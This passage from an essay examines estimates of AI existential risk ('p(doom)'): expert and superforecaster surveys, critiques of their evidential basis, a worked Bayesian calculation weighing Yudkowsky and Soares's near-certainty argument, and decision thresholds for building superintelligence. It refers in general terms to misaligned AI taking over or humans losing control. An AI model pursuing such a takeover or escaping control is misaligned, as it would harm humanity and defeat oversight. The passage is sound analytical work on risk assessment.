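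Press reports often leave out these distinctions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) cites headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the survey question also covered disempowerment.

### Why the two sides stay apart

Experts in the 2022 tournament discussed their disagreements for a few months, but few changed their minds. This suggests that missed facts or arguments were not the only reason they disagreed.

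In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people. Half were worried and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The others, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked together for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor, summarising the study, attribute many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

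The two groups were closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. This outcome is broader than extinction, but the closer estimates suggest that much of the dispute is about whether the danger will come this century. Someone who expects slow change will also expect people to have time to adapt.

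Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain part of the disagreement among AI specialists. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 of them, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned knew the fewest such concepts. People may start to worry once they understand the arguments, or people who aren't worried may see no reason to read them, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

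Researchers' expectations also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. *Existential risk from AI survey results* describes an older survey of 44 people working on AI risk, in which MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than the others. They may have understood the problem better or influenced one another. Since MIRI hires people who share its concerns, their agreement with Yudkowsky adds little independent support.

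### No precedent, no model and no record

Narayanan and Kapoor think the surveys measure moods. They reissued their essay in October 2026, saying that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence, and that people should ask the same of anyone who gives a probability of doom. They look for that evidence in three places.

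One way to estimate a probability is from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed several reference classes for extinction by AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, raises a similar difficulty. A trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems, and people are worried about future ones.

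A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how rare large ones are. Data from nuclear tests helps show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's goals will develop or how governments will react.

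The remaining reason to accept an estimate is trust in the forecaster. Someone who has predicted many elections correctly has earned some trust about the next one, but not necessarily about aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary track records hardly reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better score.

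The number of events needed depends on how the test is set up. When two people forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 events would be enough under the same scoring rule. If every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. So a test for exaggerating small risks is difficult but not hopeless, though its events would still be unlike a machine takeover. The problem also matters less for a choice between 10% and 95%, because if a forecaster says 95% about things that happen a tenth of the time, a handful of questions will show that the forecasts are far too high.

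Some forecasters do have track records on AI itself. In a contest to predict AI's progress during 2025, three members of the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did worst on questions where they overestimated progress. Their results are a reason to take their predictions of next year's benchmark scores seriously, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what a superintelligence would want.

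Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such figures as grounds for restricting AI development. They argue that officials in a democracy must justify limits on people's freedom, and that "an expert said 10%" is not a justification. They suspect that the numbers mostly convey experts' vague fears to politicians. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

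### Deciding without a number

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), an episode of Shapira's show Doom Debates, accused the essay of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". In the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, which anyone can hold about an event that has never happened and should revise as evidence comes in. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that they have no objection in principle to giving odds on unique events, and that their complaint is how little evidence supports these odds.

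A better reply is that people who decline to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a minister refuses to estimate the risk and lets a company build a superintelligence. If she would have stopped it at 20%, she has behaved as if the risk were lower than that, and nobody can ask her why she thinks so. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a 2024 response by Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, makes a related argument, that stated probabilities let people keep track of who tends to be right. (They can do so for progress in AI, though for extinction the record would arrive too late.)

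Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast about an unprecedented situation when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of the essay asked how they could know that if such forecasts are so unreliable. The same reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a defensible political principle but not evidence about the size of the danger.

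Another reader questioned what the probability assumes people will do. For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody acts, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. A comment on Hanania's article suggests that some low estimates may also assume future regulation. Estimates that do are not a reason to avoid regulating, because they count on regulation to lower the risk.

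The essay is right that none of these figures has the authority of an insurer's table, and that applies to 0.38% and 10% as much as to 95%. But when evidence is thin, probabilities near 0% or 100% are the hardest to justify.

### Doubting the argument itself

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made that thought precise in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They discussed cases in which scientists calculate that an experiment has a minute chance of causing a disaster. Such a calculation is valid only if the theory and arithmetic behind it are right, so the final estimate has to include the chance that either is wrong.

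The same test works for an argument that disaster is nearly certain. Let A stand for "the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares is sound", and suppose that someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Then:

P(doom) = P(doom, if A) × P(A) + P(doom, if not A) × P(not A)

Take a reader who finds the argument very convincing and gives it an 80% chance of being sound. If it is, she thinks doom is 99% likely. If it isn't, she falls back on a figure of 10%, close to what many worried people give. Her probability of doom is:

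0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.812

That is about 81%. To reach 95% she would have to be about 96% sure that the argument is sound. As the table shows, the result depends heavily on her fallback figure.

| Chance of doom if the argument is unsound | P(doom) if she is 80% sure of the argument | How sure she must be to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 96% |
| 50% | 89% | 92% |
| 80% | 95% | 79% |

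The 80% fallback in the bottom row needs its own support, from reasons that would hold whatever was wrong with the main argument. A defender of near-certainty may prefer that row because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion, and because Soares thinks there are many separate ways to fail. But if Yudkowsky has misjudged how training shapes goals, for example, several of Soares's hurdles become easier at once.

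The same test applies to confident optimists. Suppose a superforecaster has an argument that AI poses no danger of extinction this century, and would put the risk at 10% if that argument were wrong. To reach an overall estimate of 0.38%, he has to be about 96% sure the argument is right. To reach the estimate of below 0.01% that lists attribute to LeCun, he would have to be more than 99.9% sure.

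Yudkowsky thinks that counting opinions is a poor way to judge whether anyone can be 96% sure of an argument that so many informed people reject. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) he argued that we should trust a group of experts when its members have the means to find the truth and suffer for getting it wrong. His example of a group that failed this test was the Bank of Japan, whose governors, in his view, kept monetary policy too tight for years without suffering for it. AI researchers know how to build AI, but nobody has rewarded or punished them for predictions about superintelligence, and many of them earn their living from the technology. In their 2025 book, he and Soares compare the present study of alignment to alchemy, whose practitioners' opinions would have been a poor guide to chemistry.

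The surveys give this position some support. The researchers' median date for machines that can do everything better and more cheaply moved from 2059 to 2042 between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, so anyone who deferred to them in 2022 has since had to move their own date forward by 17 years. Deference can also hide what people think, as it did when Hinton lowered his own estimate to allow for other people's. If everybody did that before answering a survey, the result would mostly reflect what respondents believed about one another's opinions.

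These are good reasons to give the average researcher's 10% little weight. They don't make the argument for near-certain doom more likely to be sound, because Yudkowsky and Soares share the field's ignorance. If alignment is at the stage of alchemy, nobody should be very sure how an untried experiment will turn out. Christiano, Carlsmith and MacAskill have spent years on these questions and share many of the premises, yet they reject near-certainty. A confidence of 96% in the argument is too high for a reader who can't identify the mistake each of them is making.

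### Whether 10% and 95% call for different decisions

Falling short of 95% may matter less than it seems. A risk researcher whose comment appears in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, says we care about p(doom) only in relation to specific decisions. We therefore need to know which decisions would change if the figure were different.

Consider a simple choice between building superintelligence and never building it. Let p be the probability of doom if it is built, B the value of its benefits if all goes well, and L the loss if it doesn't. Building is worth it on average only if:

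p < B / (B + L)

If doom is nine times as bad as the benefits are good, the highest acceptable risk is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit falls to 1%. Someone who accepts the second ratio would refuse a 10% risk as firmly as a 95% one. One of Hanania's readers argues similarly that whether the risk is 2% or 17%, the task is to lower it by a few orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because a large enough loss makes any probability decisive. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God. The objection is fair when someone multiplies a one-in-a-billion guess by trillions of future lives, but it is much weaker at 10%, a risk no regulator would accept for a bridge or a medicine.

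People with similar estimates disagree about what to do. The median estimate among researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey was 10%, and 72% of them wanted more research on AI safety. But when asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. Opinion may have shifted, or the newer survey may have used a different sample and question.

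The safety leaders' priorities were also hard to guess from their median of 25%. On balance, they wanted slightly fewer resources to go to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and many more to preventing people from using AI to seize power. Harford describes a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want mainframes or laptops. A probability of doom has the same limitation, because it doesn't show which danger accounts for most of the risk.

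The exact probability of doom matters when preventing superintelligence is itself dangerous. Suppose that without a treaty there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and that a treaty would certainly stop them but carries a 6% risk of a war as bad as doom. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing doom, the treaty removes a 5% risk and adds a 6% risk. If the chance is 95%, the treaty removes a 47.5% risk and would be worth signing even if it were much more dangerous.

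The size of the probability also matters to a company that considers itself more careful than its rivals. If it believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing doom and a rival's 20%, it can argue that building superintelligence first makes everyone safer. If the figures are 95% and 97%, winning the race would barely improve anyone's chances, and the company's best hope would be to get the race stopped.
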